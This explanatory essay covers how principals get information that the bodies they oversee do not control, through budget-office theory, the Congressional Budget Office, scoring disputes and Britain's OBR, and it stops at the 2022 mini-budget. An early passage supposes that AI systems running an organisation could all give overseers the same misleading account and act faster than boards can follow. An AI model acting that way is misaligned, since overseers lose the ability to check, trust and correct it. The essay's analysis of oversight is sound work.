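# Independent information channels for principals: budget offices, auditors, board counsel and rival AI advisers

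## Why a principal needs a source the organisation does not control

People who are formally in charge of an organisation usually learn what it does from the organisation itself. Ministers read briefs that their officials wrote, company directors read papers that managers prepared, and legislators vote on budgets using figures from the agencies that will spend the money. Several kinds of institution supply a second account. Some legislatures have budget offices, such as the Congressional Budget Office in the United States, that make their own cost estimates. Auditors and inspectors general examine accounts and conduct, company boards hire their own lawyers, and some AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside the firm. More recent proposals would have competing AI systems brief the people who oversee organisations run largely by AI.

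When the owners of flats in an apartment block hire a company to manage the building, the owners are the principal, because the company acts in their name and they are entitled to direct it. The company is the overseen body, because it acts for the owners and knows more than they do about its work. Its yearly report is an information channel, meaning a regular route by which facts about that work reach the owners. If the owners have no other source on the company's costs and conduct, the company holds an information monopoly, which they can break by hiring a surveyor. The surveyor is an independent channel as long as the company cannot write the surveyor's findings, veto them or punish the surveyor for them.

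### What an approval proves

Suppose the company recommends a new roof and the owners vote for it, as they have voted for everything it recommended in the past ten years. That record fits two different situations. The company may propose only what the owners want, knowing they would spot and refuse anything else. Or the owners may have no idea whether the roof needs replacing.

Political scientists have argued over the same ambiguity in parliaments, where ordinary members often pass ministers' proposals unchanged. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue that these votes do not show who is in charge, because they look the same whether or not the proposals harm the principal. They argue that control depends on whether the principal knows enough to tell if a proposal is better for it than the status quo, and on whether the proposal that is best for the expert is also best for the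 principal. The principal ends up no worse off than before if either condition holds, but may approve something harmful if neither does.

A principal may rubber-stamp proposals for good reason rather than out of laziness. *Formal and Real Authority* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide from actual control over the decision. In its model, a poorly informed principal does best by approving whatever the subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could turn out worse. An approval is evidence of control only to the extent that the principal would have been less likely to approve a bad proposal. When everything the principal knows comes from the body making the proposal, and that body can make good and bad proposals look alike, the principal is equally likely to approve either, so its approval is no evidence of control. Most real cases are milder, because many organisations are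 honest and others fear that a false report will be exposed.

That fear may weaken in an AI-run organisation, meaning a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems do most of the work and make most operating decisions. Human staff leak information. A bookkeeper grumbles to a neighbour, an engineer resigns and explains why, and a false report to the board usually needs several people to keep to the same story. These channels are poor even now. In *Outside Information and the Degree of Monopoly Power of a Public Bureau*, Spencer (1980) observes that a subordinate who reveals an agency's true costs can expect an unpleasant life there, that the overseers may suspect ulterior motives, and that documentary proof is very expensive if it exists at all. With few human staff, principals mostly lose even these channels. The AI systems that do the work also report on it, copies of one model could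 all give the same misleading account without anyone arranging it, and they may make decisions faster than a human board can read about them.

Software can log its actions more fully than any human office does, and a board could in principle read the logs or question a separate copy of the system. How much that helps depends on who holds the logs and whether anyone on the board's side can interpret them, so the board still needs a source of its own.

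### Niskanen's bureau

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) gives the best-known account of the harm an information monopoly can do. It models a government bureau and the legislature that funds it. The head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power, patronage and ease of management all tend to grow with it. The only constraint is that the budget must cover the cost of the output the head has promised. The bureau offers a whole programme for a whole budget, which the legislature can accept or reject, instead of selling its services one at a time.

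*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) restates the model in its simplest algebraic form. Let Q be the amount of output.

- Value to the legislature: aQ − bQ². Each further unit is worth less than the one before.
- Lowest possible cost: cQ + dQ². Each further unit costs more.
- Surplus: the value minus the budget that the legislature pays.

The legislature will accept any budget up to the full value, so the head asks for the full value and then raises Q for as long as that budget still covers the cost. The two are equal at Q = (a − c)/(b + d). (If the value peaks earlier, at a/2b, the head stops there, because more output would bring in less money.)

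Take a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 0.5, with money in thousands of dollars. The value peaks at 2,500 with 50 units, but these would cost 3,250, so the head cannot supply that many. The bureau supplies 60/1.5 = 40 units, which are worth 4,000 − 1,600 = 2,400 and cost 1,600 + 800 = 2,400. The legislature pays exactly what the units are worth to it, so it gains nothing from having the bureau.

The best output is half that. Value minus cost is 60Q − 1.5Q², which is largest at Q = 20, where the service is worth 1,600 and costs 1,000, a surplus of 600. Each unit beyond 20 costs more than it is worth. At 40 units, one more would cost about 80 and be worth about 20.

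Niskanen points out that when the budget only just covers the minimum cost, a search for waste finds none. The bureau in the example really does spend 2,400, without theft or idling, so its accounts would pass an honest audit. But the legislature doesn't know what the service would cost at 20 units, because it has never run at that level. Spencer works out that, to hide the whole surplus, the head must convince the legislature that 20 units would cost at least 1,600, or 80 each, and that economies of scale bring the cost down to 60 each at 40 units. In fact, the cost per unit rises from 50 to 60 over that range.

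If the legislature learns the true cost schedule, it can order 20 units, pay 1,000 and keep the 600, so it should pay at most 600 for the information. It must also be able to act on what it learns. Spencer assumes that the overseers can keep replacing the head of the bureau until someone accepts their terms. A legislature that could neither dismiss the head nor buy elsewhere might know the true cost and still face the same offer.

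The legislature can benefit from knowing much less than the full schedule. Suppose it knows only that the bureau's average cost curve crosses the legislature's demand curve, so there is some price per unit at which the bureau could cover its costs and the legislature would want to buy. Spencer shows that the legislature can then refuse package deals, insist on a price per unit and choose the quantity itself. A head who wants a large bureau then does best by quoting the true average cost at the crossing point, which is 52 a unit. The legislature buys 24 units and keeps a surplus of 576, nearly all of what it would get with full information.

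The result is worse if the head prefers slack, meaning money above the necessary cost that can be spent on extra staff or an easier life. Such a head quotes 76 a unit, sells 12 units and leaves the legislature 144. Under the all-or-nothing offer, the same head would supply the right amount, 20 units, but charge 1,600 for it. That charge would include waste that an auditor could find.

### An objection from the legislature's side

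Miller and Moe thought that Niskanen had left out the legislature's side of the bargain. In his model, the legislature announces the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the bureau choose, which they found odd behaviour for a buyer. Real legislatures make the final budget decision themselves and decide how to conduct the negotiation.

Miller and Moe therefore let the legislature set two rules. The first is that it pays a flat price per unit, as they saw in defence procurement, where a congressional committee weighing aircraft for close air support had a price for each candidate ($4.6 million for a Harrier). The second is whether it reveals its demand before the bureau quotes. If it does, it gets Spencer's result, buying 24 units and keeping 576. If it conceals its demand, the bureau has to state how much it would supply at every possible price without knowing which price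 it will get. At any given price, the largest budget comes from the largest output that the price will cover, so a budget-maximising head can do no better than report the true average cost. The legislature then picks 20 units at 50 each from the schedule and keeps the full 600, having learned the monopoly bureau's true costs without an outside source.

The table gives the results for both kinds of head. The results for a slack-seeking head facing a concealed demand come from Miller and Moe's formulas for a private contractor, which they say also describe a bureaucrat who values slack.

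| Terms of the bargain | What the head wants | Output | Budget | Legislature's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer, cost unknown | Large budget | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing offer, cost unknown | Slack | 20 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Price per unit, demand revealed | Large budget | 24 | 1,248 | 576 |
| Price per unit, demand revealed | Slack | 12 | 912 | 144 |
| Price per unit, demand concealed | Large budget | 20 | 1,000 | 600 |
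| Price per unit, demand concealed | Slack | 15 | 825 | 450 |
| True cost known | Either | 20 | 1,000 | 600 |

The objection succeeds against Niskanen's strongest claim, that a bureau with an information monopoly takes everything, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without independent sources. Concealment works only while the bureau cannot guess what the legislature wants, and a bureau that has dealt with the same committee for twenty years can guess fairly well. Miller and Moe concede that one enthusiastic member could leak the committee's valuation. They also find that if demand is known and the flat-price rule no longer applies, the bureau's head can report a cost schedule that closely tracks the legislature's valuation. Output then returns to Niskanen's 40 units if the committee shares the views of the whole house.

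A principal gains from facts about the bureau but can lose by revealing facts about itself, so more analysis does not always help it. Reforms such as zero-based budgeting ask policymakers to set out in detail what they want and what it should cost, which also reveals to the bureau how much they would be willing to pay. Miller and Moe expected such reforms to make overspending worse.

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, reviewed the empirical studies and found little support for the full model. A budget-maximising head would never expand past the point where the total budget starts to shrink, yet in one survey that Conybeare cites, only 6 of 19 estimates put public services short of that point. Most of those studies covered local governments, whose funders may be better informed than a national legislature.

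Mehay and Gonzalez (1987), in *Outside Information and the Monopoly Power of a Public Bureau*, tested the informational part more directly. They studied local bureaus that sold some of their services to outside customers at a price per unit, under an arrangement known as the Lakewood Plan. As a by-product, these sales gave the bureaus' own overseers a second source of information about costs, which appeared to change the bureaus' bargaining power. This is one study of local services, but it bears on the mechanism discussed here. The worked numbers illustrate how an information monopoly can cost a principal money, and don't imply that real bureaus take the whole surplus.

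### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Abdication or Delegation?*, Mathew McCubbins doubts that a monopoly on information is the real difficulty. He argues that legislators can ask staff, interest groups and private citizens, but that it is hard to judge whether what they hear is accurate. To do so, they don't have to master the technical detail, but they do need enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests. There are two main ways to get it.

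McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the two kinds of oversight police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the principal actively looks for problems. For Congress, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, this involves reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, the principal sets up rules that let other people watch the agency and complain, and then waits. Owners who inspect the boiler room every month are patrolling, while those who wait for a resident to report cold water are relying on an alarm.

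McCubbins thinks politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. With alarms, they spend no time searching where nothing is wrong, any problem that reaches them already matters to a constituent, and they can take credit for fixing it. But alarms depend on procedures. In the United States, many of these come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to give notice before they make a new policy, invite comments, address the evidence people submit and use it to justify their decisions. An affected company or campaign group can therefore learn of a planned decision and contact its representative before the agency makes it.

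It is less clear how much Congress relies on alarms. McCubbins cites research that found them to be the most common form of congressional oversight. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, report from newer data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This at least casts doubt on the idea that Congress mostly waits for alarms.

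Alarms don't catch a bureau like Niskanen's, because they depend on someone noticing a harm and caring enough to complain. The people who use the bureau's service receive 40 units when 20 would have been right, so they have no complaint. Its suppliers also benefit, and Niskanen expected them to be among its main supporters. The loss falls on taxpayers in amounts too small for any one of them to notice. McCubbins remarks that diffuse groups that fail to take part are unlikely to become an electoral force, so members of Congress do not suffer politically for overlooking them. That may satisfy a legislator seeking re-election, but a principal that wants to know whether it is overpaying will need somebody on patrol, and if its members lack the time or training, they will have to send someone else.

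### Six questions to ask of any channel

If the principal sends someone else to find out, that person may also mislead it. Lupia and McCubbins list four conditions that let a principal learn from an informant whose claims it cannot check itself: the informant takes a visible action that requires some sacrifice, lying carries a penalty, the informant wants roughly what the principal wants, or someone is likely to verify the claim.

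They illustrate the penalty with a small example. An informant receives $19 if the principal accepts proposal X, $24 if it accepts proposal Y, and $11 if it refuses. Both proposals are bad for the principal, so the informant has to lie to get either accepted. Lying gains the informant $8 for X and $13 for Y, so a $10 penalty stops the first lie but not the second. Safeguards of this kind work only up to some level of temptation, and an overseen body with enough at stake can tempt an informant beyond it.

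Real channels differ in how far their rules create these conditions. Later sections compare them using the same six questions for each.

1. What can the channel see? A surveyor without a key to the boiler room can report only on the lobby. Niskanen's legislature needed an estimate of what a smaller programme would cost, which no inspection of actual spending would reveal.
2. Who appoints and removes its head? If the overseen body does, or has a strong say, candour can cost the head the job. This is one route to capture, in which a channel comes to serve the body it reports on. Career prospects and plain familiarity are others.
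3. Who pays? An overseen body that sets the fee can reward a friendly report, and anyone who controls the budget can starve a channel without ever closing it.
4. Who decides what it publishes? A finding that goes only to the overseen body's managers may never reach the principal. Publication also lets outsiders check the channel's own work.
5. Has it the skill? An independent reviewer who cannot follow the subject has to rely on the overseen body's explanations, and then the principal is hearing the same source twice.
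6. Does the principal use it? The owners can commission an excellent survey and still vote for the roof without opening it.

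## The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is an agency of about 270 people that analyzes the federal budget and works only for the United States Congress. It projects spending, revenue and deficits ten years ahead and estimates how individual bills would change them. The president has a separate budget staff, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and until the mid-1970s Congress relied mostly on its figures. Each committee handled its own part of the budget, a small joint staff estimated the effects of tax bills, and nobody in Congress had the job of projecting the totals.

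That changed after Richard Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated for social programmes. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a hostile review of CBO by Open the Books, a group that campaigns for transparency in public spending, traces the office to this quarrel. Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which set up a budget committee in each chamber, created CBO to serve them, and restricted the withholding of funds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, issues rulings on such withholding.

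The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint CBO's director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. The president has no say in who runs the office, and Congress sets its budget. CBO is therefore independent of the executive branch but depends on the legislators who use its work. OMB still produces its own forecasts, so Congress has two sets to compare. In Britain, the government adopts the independent budget office's forecast as its own.

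Alice Rivlin, an economist from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, became the first director in 1975 and stayed until 1983. The House had wanted a small staff to check the sums, while the Senate had wanted something closer to a policy institute, and this disagreement left Rivlin some freedom to decide what the office would be. She hired for professional skill regardless of party, published the office's work, and had it describe the effects of policies without recommending for or against them. CBO still states in its reports that they make no recommendations. In 1977 the office concluded that President Carter's energy plan would save less energy than the White House claimed. This displeased the leaders of both chambers, who were Democrats, as were Carter and Rivlin. In 1981 the office projected larger deficits under President Reagan's budget than the administration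 did.

### From request to score

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of bills that committees approve. The 1974 act gives the two budget committees priority over the committees that handle appropriations and taxes, and CBO helps individual members as time allows. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), which followed a House oversight hearing, CBO explained that it receives far more requests than it can meet. It now does more of its work while bills are still in draft, giving committees early figures in confidence.

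The analysts start from a baseline, which is a projection of spending and revenue if the bill does not pass. The score is the difference between the baseline and a second projection in which the bill becomes law. The baseline mostly follows current law, but a 1985 statute requires some exceptions. CBO must assume that most large spending programmes continue after they expire, that Social Security pensions and highway grants are paid in full even when their trust funds run out, and that certain excise taxes are extended. In the January 2025 baseline, the spending assumptions added $3.5 trillion to projected spending over 2026–2035 and the excise tax assumption added $0.4 trillion to revenue, so together they increased the projected deficit by $3.1 trillion.

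CBO also has to judge what the administration will do. Once an agency finalises a regulation, CBO includes the regulation's full budgetary effect in its baseline. If the agency has only proposed the regulation, CBO usually counts half of that effect, so a proposal that would save $10 billion is counted as saving $5 billion.

Section 71301 of the 2025 tax and spending law, for example, stops several groups of immigrants, including people with pending asylum claims, from receiving tax credits towards health insurance. CBO took figures from the immigration service and the State Department on how many people belonged to those groups. It adjusted the figures to match its own population projections and to reflect court rulings and administrative actions up to 10 April 2025, then worked out how many people would meet the income rules. Finally, it estimated how many of those people would have claimed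 the credit, expecting recent immigrants to use federal benefits less than similar people born in the country. CBO estimated that, over 2025–2034, an average of 800,000 fewer people would have marketplace insurance each year and direct spending would be about $70 billion lower in total.

For tax provisions, CBO uses estimates from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, as the law requires. A conventional score excludes the interest on any extra borrowing and the effect on the budget of any change in the size of the economy (CBO 2026). CBO has estimated both separately for major bills.

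In *Transparency at CBO* (2026), a yearly report on its openness, the office explains that it sends finished estimates to the bill's sponsor, the budget committees, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee concerned, and posts them online at about the same time. The sponsor therefore cannot suppress a final estimate, but one who dislikes an early, confidential estimate can still rewrite or drop the bill, and the public may never know.

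### What the office can see

Most of the facts behind a score come from the agencies that would run the programme. Section 201(d) of the 1974 act requires executive agencies to give the CBO whatever information its director decides is necessary, except for "material the disclosure of which would be a violation of law". That exception is wide because separate statutes protect tax returns, census answers, and much commercial and medical information.

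*The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) reports that CBO can often get the information it needs just by asking. Its analysts call their counterparts at an agency to learn how the agency would carry out a proposal. Replies tend to be slower when the request is new, or when the information would help CBO estimate the cost of a policy that the agency opposes. Confidential records usually require a formal agreement. CBO had more than 20 in force, and negotiating one had taken from less than a month to five years. Negotiations can take too long for a bill that is about to get a vote, so CBO uses confidential data mostly for long-term and recurring work.

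An overseen body can therefore weaken this channel by responding slowly, without refusing any request. It is hard to tell how much of the delay is deliberate, because an extra layer of internal review looks the same from outside whether its purpose is accuracy or delay. CBO acknowledges that the reviews may make the information more accurate.

Congress tried to improve CBO's access to data with the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act, which became law on 30 September 2024. The act affirms CBO's existing duty, under the 1974 act, to protect data as strictly as the agency that supplied them. CBO says the new law has strengthened its access to key data, but the law did not give the office a general right to see tax records.

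Student aid showed the limits of the act. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* for fiscal year 2027, Phillip Swagel, CBO's director since 2019, told a House subcommittee that the Department of Education had for many years given CBO data on the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In summer 2024 the department began to receive some of this information directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Income data from the IRS is federal tax information, which CBO has no authority to see for this purpose. Swagel expected the change to significantly reduce the office's ability to analyse student aid from spring 2026, and he asked Congress to amend the tax code.

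A department improved its own source of data. Together with a privacy law written for other reasons, that was enough to leave CBO with less information, even if nobody intended it. CBO had already underestimated 2025 spending on higher education by $53 billion, mostly because of how the administration accounted for changes to student loans.

### Staff, money and the 2025 breach

Swagel requested $76.3 million for fiscal year 2027, about a dollar for every $92,000 the federal government spends. CBO had 274 employees in March 2026. It expected to shrink to about 268 by leaving posts empty, but wanted to grow to 285. It has less than half the staff of the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' general questions, and less than a tenth of GAO's.

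CBO's budget was squeezed partly by the cost of security after it learned in autumn 2025 that someone had gained access to some of its emails. The Washington Examiner reported the breach on 6 November. Congress added $2.75 million for security, but CBO expected to commit more than $7.1 million to it in fiscal year 2026, which left funding for everything else flat while payroll costs rose.

Swagel's testimony does not identify the intruder or describe what the emails contained. Such a breach can do more harm to an office that advises committees in confidence than to one that only publishes. Anyone reading the office's emails might learn what a committee was considering before other legislators did, and committees that feared this might consult CBO later or less openly.

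The shortage of staff limits what CBO can give Congress. When a representative asked why CBO's projections of new drugs leave out uses that doctors discover after approval, the office replied that it had lacked the resources to include them. It gave a similar reason for not publishing preliminary estimates before committees vote.

### How accurate the numbers are

Each January CBO checks its forecasts against the previous fiscal year's results. For 2025, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection, updated for later laws, had put revenue 6% too low and spending 2% too low. These errors partly offset each other, and the deficit was $214 billion smaller than projected. That difference was 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with an average error of 1.1% over the previous forty years.

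CBO's January 2025 projection overestimated the deficit by $101 billion. CBO does not try to predict major changes in administrative policy, so it had projected customs duties from the tariffs in force on 17 January. The Trump administration then raised tariffs, and duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion. Excluding customs duties, CBO underestimated the deficit by $13 billion, on a total of nearly $2 trillion.

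CBO's largest errors in its history came in the years around the pandemic. It underestimated the fiscal year 2023 deficit by about $1 trillion, or 3.9% of GDP, and overestimated the 2021 deficit by the same share of GDP.

The White House also makes forecasts, so CBO's accuracy alone doesn't show what Congress gained by having its own office. In its budget for fiscal year 2027, the White House compared its past economic forecasts with those of CBO and the Blue Chip panel, a group of private forecasters. The table gives the results since 2002 in percentage points. The average error shows bias, while the average size of the errors ignores their direction. A forecaster who is one point too high one year and one point too low the next has an average error of zero and an average size of one point.

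| Forecast | Measure | White House | CBO | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, two years | Average error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | Average size | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflation, two years | Average error | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| | Average size | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Short-term interest rate, two years | Average error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| | Average size | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short-term interest rate, six years | Average error | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
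| | Average size | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

All three forecasters overestimated growth, but the White House's error was more than twice as large as the others'. The White House attributes this partly to its assumption that Congress will enact the president's proposals, whereas CBO assumes that current law continues. Some of the gap therefore reflects different policy assumptions rather than wishful thinking. If Congress takes the president's growth forecast as the likely outcome, though, the effect on Congress is much the same whatever the cause of the gap.

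Optimistic growth assumptions also do the most to reduce projected deficits. By the White House's rule of thumb, growth one percentage point lower in every year from 2026 to 2036 would add $4.3 trillion to deficits. The 2027 budget assumed growth averaging 3.0% over that period, while CBO's latest forecasts at the time were mostly around 1.8%. The president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) had earlier projected about 4% a year for 2025 to 2028. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* puts actual growth at about 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in 2026, but cautions that many other things changed and that a missed projection is not necessarily a bad one.

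CBO forecast inflation and interest rates no better than the White House did. The six-year interest rate forecasts clearly show correlated errors, meaning mistakes that separate advisers tend to make on the same cases. For CBO, the White House and Wall Street alike, the average error equals the average size of the errors, so practically every forecast was too high. A legislator who compared the three would have been reassured by their agreement on a rate that was almost two percentage points too high.

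CBO did not clearly do better than the administration on deficits either. CBO (2024) compared their records and found similar errors in near-term projections. For the coming budget year, the administration's average miss was 1.8% of GDP and CBO's was 1.1%, but these figures don't measure the same thing because CBO adjusts its projections for laws passed later, while the administration assumes that its own proposals will pass.

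The two offices also disagree about the direction of CBO's errors. CBO found that it had overestimated the deficit in about two-thirds of years, but the White House states in a footnote to its chapter, without giving figures, that CBO's deficit forecasts have on average been too small. CBO's adjustment for later laws may explain the difference, since those laws often add to deficits.

CBO's independence seems to have given Congress a less optimistic view of growth than OMB's, and otherwise a second opinion of about the same quality. The Blue Chip panel did as well as CBO, so for economic forecasts almost any competent source without a stake in the president's plans might have been enough. But private forecasters don't estimate the cost of hundreds of bills a year, and they have no right to agencies' data. The record also can't show what OMB would have forecast if it had never had to expect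 rival forecasts.

### The critics' case

Open the Books accepts that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally reliable, but argues that the office has badly misestimated large, contested laws, where members most need a good estimate. Checks on the baseline only partly answer this criticism, because errors in the other direction can offset a bad estimate for one law.

Open the Books' most persuasive example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. CBO first estimated that the act would reduce deficits by $238 billion over ten years, an estimate that included about $400 billion of energy measures. By 2024, according to Open the Books, the expected cost of the energy credits had risen to about $786 billion, and the act was expected to add $300 billion to deficits. The newer figures cover a later period, which the group gives as 2024–2044, apparently a mistake for 2024–2034. A shift of two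 years would explain some of the increase but probably not most of it. Many of the credits had no overall limit, so their cost depended on how many firms and households claimed them.

The group's other examples are weaker. It claims a trillion-dollar miss on the Affordable Care Act's insurance provisions because CBO's estimate was $788 billion in 2010 and $1.76 trillion in 2012. But the estimates cover different periods, 2010–2019 and 2012–2022, and the main provisions began only in 2014, as the group partly acknowledges. By the group's own later figures, total spending was below CBO's projection. In 2014 CBO projected nearly $1 trillion for insurance subsidies and $802 billion for the expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, over the coming decade. Actual spending from 2014 to 2024 was $694 billion and $873 billion respectively. For the 2009 stimulus, CBO's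 estimate rose from $787 billion to nearly $840 billion, an error of about 7%.

A dispute over tax enforcement is harder to settle. CBO estimated that extra money for the IRS would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024, and Representative Andrew Clyde pointed out that the reported figure was $1.3 billion. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only particular initiatives and that the IRS had not tracked everything the new funding brought in. CBO had also cut its projection in February 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. The reply is reasonable, but the IRS's records limit both the forecast and any later check on it. If the IRS did not track the money, nobody can establish how wrong the estimate was, and CBO can't learn much from it.

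Some critics think CBO's projections are biased against tax cuts. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) argues that the office repeatedly underestimates revenue, which makes tax cuts look less affordable. Over 1983–2024, CBO overestimated revenue about as often as it underestimated it. The recent record supports the critics more. By Open the Books' count, CBO underestimated revenue in five of the six fiscal years from 2020 to 2025. But those six years are weak evidence of a lasting bias, because they included a pandemic, high inflation and the new tariffs, and because the one overestimate, for 2023, was large, at 11%.

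Critics have a stronger case against CBO's secrecy. The office is not covered by freedom of information law and does not publish its staff's names or salaries. It has posted code that lets outsiders rerun some of its models, but many others use protected data and can't be released. Representative Lloyd Smucker asked why the office does not attach a confidence level to its estimates, as intelligence agencies do. CBO answered that it gives ranges for some major projections, but that calculating them for every bill would delay estimates that committees need, and that the data are often lacking. That defence is reasonable for hundreds of minor bills, but less so for a law like the Inflation Reduction Act, where a range might have shown members that the law could cost money instead of saving it.

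Representative Glenn Grothman complained that committee members can vote on a bill without any estimate, even though CBO may have given informal figures to its drafters. The drafters can also adjust the bill until its score is acceptable. CBO replied that anyone in Congress who asks can have its preliminary information on public proposals, and that early figures are often partial or soon out of date. At the November 2025 hearing, members of the House Budget Committee pressed Swagel on the benefits of an independent audit.

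### Two baselines for one bill

In 2017 Congress cut income taxes, with most of the cuts for individuals due to expire at the end of 2025. In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed to make them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. They used reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under this procedure, Title VII of the bill, which contained the tax provisions, could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034, and under the Byrd Rule any senator could object if the title added to deficits after 2034.

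Whether the title met these limits depended on the baseline. CBO's baseline followed the 1985 statute, under which most income tax cuts expire on schedule. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, set a different baseline that assumed the cuts would continue as current policy. According to The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*, the majority leader, John Thune, cited section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which also created CBO, as authority for this.

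The owners of the block of flats could have the same argument. Suppose their caretaker earns $30,000 a year on a contract that ends in December, and the management company proposes to renew it at $28,000. The renewal costs $28,000 compared with having no caretaker and saves $2,000 compared with continuing at $30,000, but the owners pay the same amount whichever comparison they use.

The committee posted the text on 27 June. CBO published an estimate using Graham's baseline on 28 June and one using its own baseline on 29 June. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked in writing whether Title VII broke the limits. Swagel (2025) replied on 29 June in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, giving the figures using CBO's baseline and putting those using Graham's in footnotes.

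| | CBO's January 2025 baseline | Senate Budget chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring tax cuts | End on schedule | Continue |
| Effect of Title VII on deficits, 2025–2034 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Reduces by $0.3 trillion |
| Adds more than $1.5 trillion? | Yes | No |
| Adds to deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The figures in the right-hand column leave out interactions with other parts of the bill. The columns differ by about $3.8 trillion because their baselines make different assumptions about what would happen without the bill. The taxes people would pay under the bill are the same in both columns.

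There was a serious argument for Graham's choice. CBO's baseline already assumes that expiring spending programmes continue, so a Republican could reasonably ask why extending an expiring tax cut should count as a new cost when extending an expiring benefit does not. For example, the baseline included $1.1 trillion over 2026–2035 for food assistance whose authorisation would run out, so a bill that only extended the programme would appear to cost nothing.

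The reply is that the spending rule was already in place and known to everybody when they voted, whereas the chairman changed the treatment of tax cuts for this particular bill. In 2017 the expiry date had lowered the official cost of the cuts, because the years after 2025 were left out of the estimate. Graham's baseline left out the cost of extending them too, so several trillion dollars of lost revenue would never have appeared in a score that bound the Senate. This seems the stronger argument, although a permanent rule treating taxes and spending alike would meet both sides' objections.

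The change came from the majority in Congress, CBO's own principal, which had a good legal claim to choose the question. The executive branch did not rewrite or block the estimate. CBO could answer the question as set, publish the answer to the usual one beside it, and reply to the minority when it asked, but it could not decide which figure would govern the procedure. A channel can be fully independent of the body it reports on and still lose much of its influence in this way.

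Senators could find the larger figure before the vote. *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025) reported CBO's estimate for the whole bill on 29 June. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 50 on 1 July, and the president signed the final version three days later. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley publicised CBO's estimate for the enacted law, which was $3.4 trillion over ten years, excluding interest.

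The scores still constrained the bill somewhat. Even under Graham's baseline, tax cuts that went beyond current policy counted as new costs. Republicans pointed to more than $1.6 trillion of spending cuts to offset them, including an estimated $930 billion from Medicaid.

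## Budget watchdogs that were bypassed or closed

Many countries have a body that does some of CBO's work, usually called a fiscal council. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a paper from the Resolution Foundation, a London think tank, counts 35 of them in 29 rich countries. A government that dislikes what its council reports can bypass or weaken it. British ministers announced large tax cuts without asking their council for a forecast, Canadian departments refused to give theirs data, and the Hungarian parliament removed its council's staff.

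### How the Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts

Until 2010 the British Treasury made the official forecasts for its own budgets, and outsiders suspected it of adjusting the forecasts to suit ministers. George Osborne, then chancellor (the finance minister), gave the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which now produces the single official forecast that Parliament receives.

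The chancellor picks the date of the budget and normally gives at least ten weeks' notice, according to the OBR's guide to the process. The OBR first forecasts the economy assuming policy stays the same. It passes its assumptions about wages, profits and inflation to the tax authority and other departments, whose analysts forecast each tax and type of spending. The OBR adds these up and, about six weeks before the budget, tells the chancellor by how much the government would meet or miss its fiscal rules, its own limits on borrowing and debt. Up to two more rounds follow as new data arrive.

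Meanwhile, the Treasury sends the OBR a list of measures it is considering. The department responsible for each measure estimates how much it would raise or cost, and the OBR questions the estimate until it can endorse the figure as "reasonable and central". If they can't agree, the OBR uses its own figure and says so publicly. It publishes the finished forecast as soon as the chancellor finishes the budget speech.

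In some ways the OBR has a stronger legal position than CBO. The 2011 act that put it on a statutory footing gives it a right to all government information it reasonably needs. The Treasury cannot appoint or dismiss any of the three members of the OBR's governing committee without the consent of a committee of MPs, as the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out. But the OBR has to negotiate for its funding, which comes out of the Treasury's allocation. Curtice and colleagues point out that Belgium's official forecaster has twice the OBR's staff and the Dutch one about three times as many, though both serve much smaller countries. A further weakness in 2022 was that the OBR depended on the chancellor to commission a forecast.

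### September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng chancellor. The OBR gave Kwarteng a draft forecast that day and offered to update it for his new policies in time for his first statement, according to a letter from its chair, Richard Hughes, quoted in The Independent. Kwarteng did not take up the offer. On 23 September he announced a "growth plan", soon known as the mini-budget, with £45 billion of tax cuts and no forecast.

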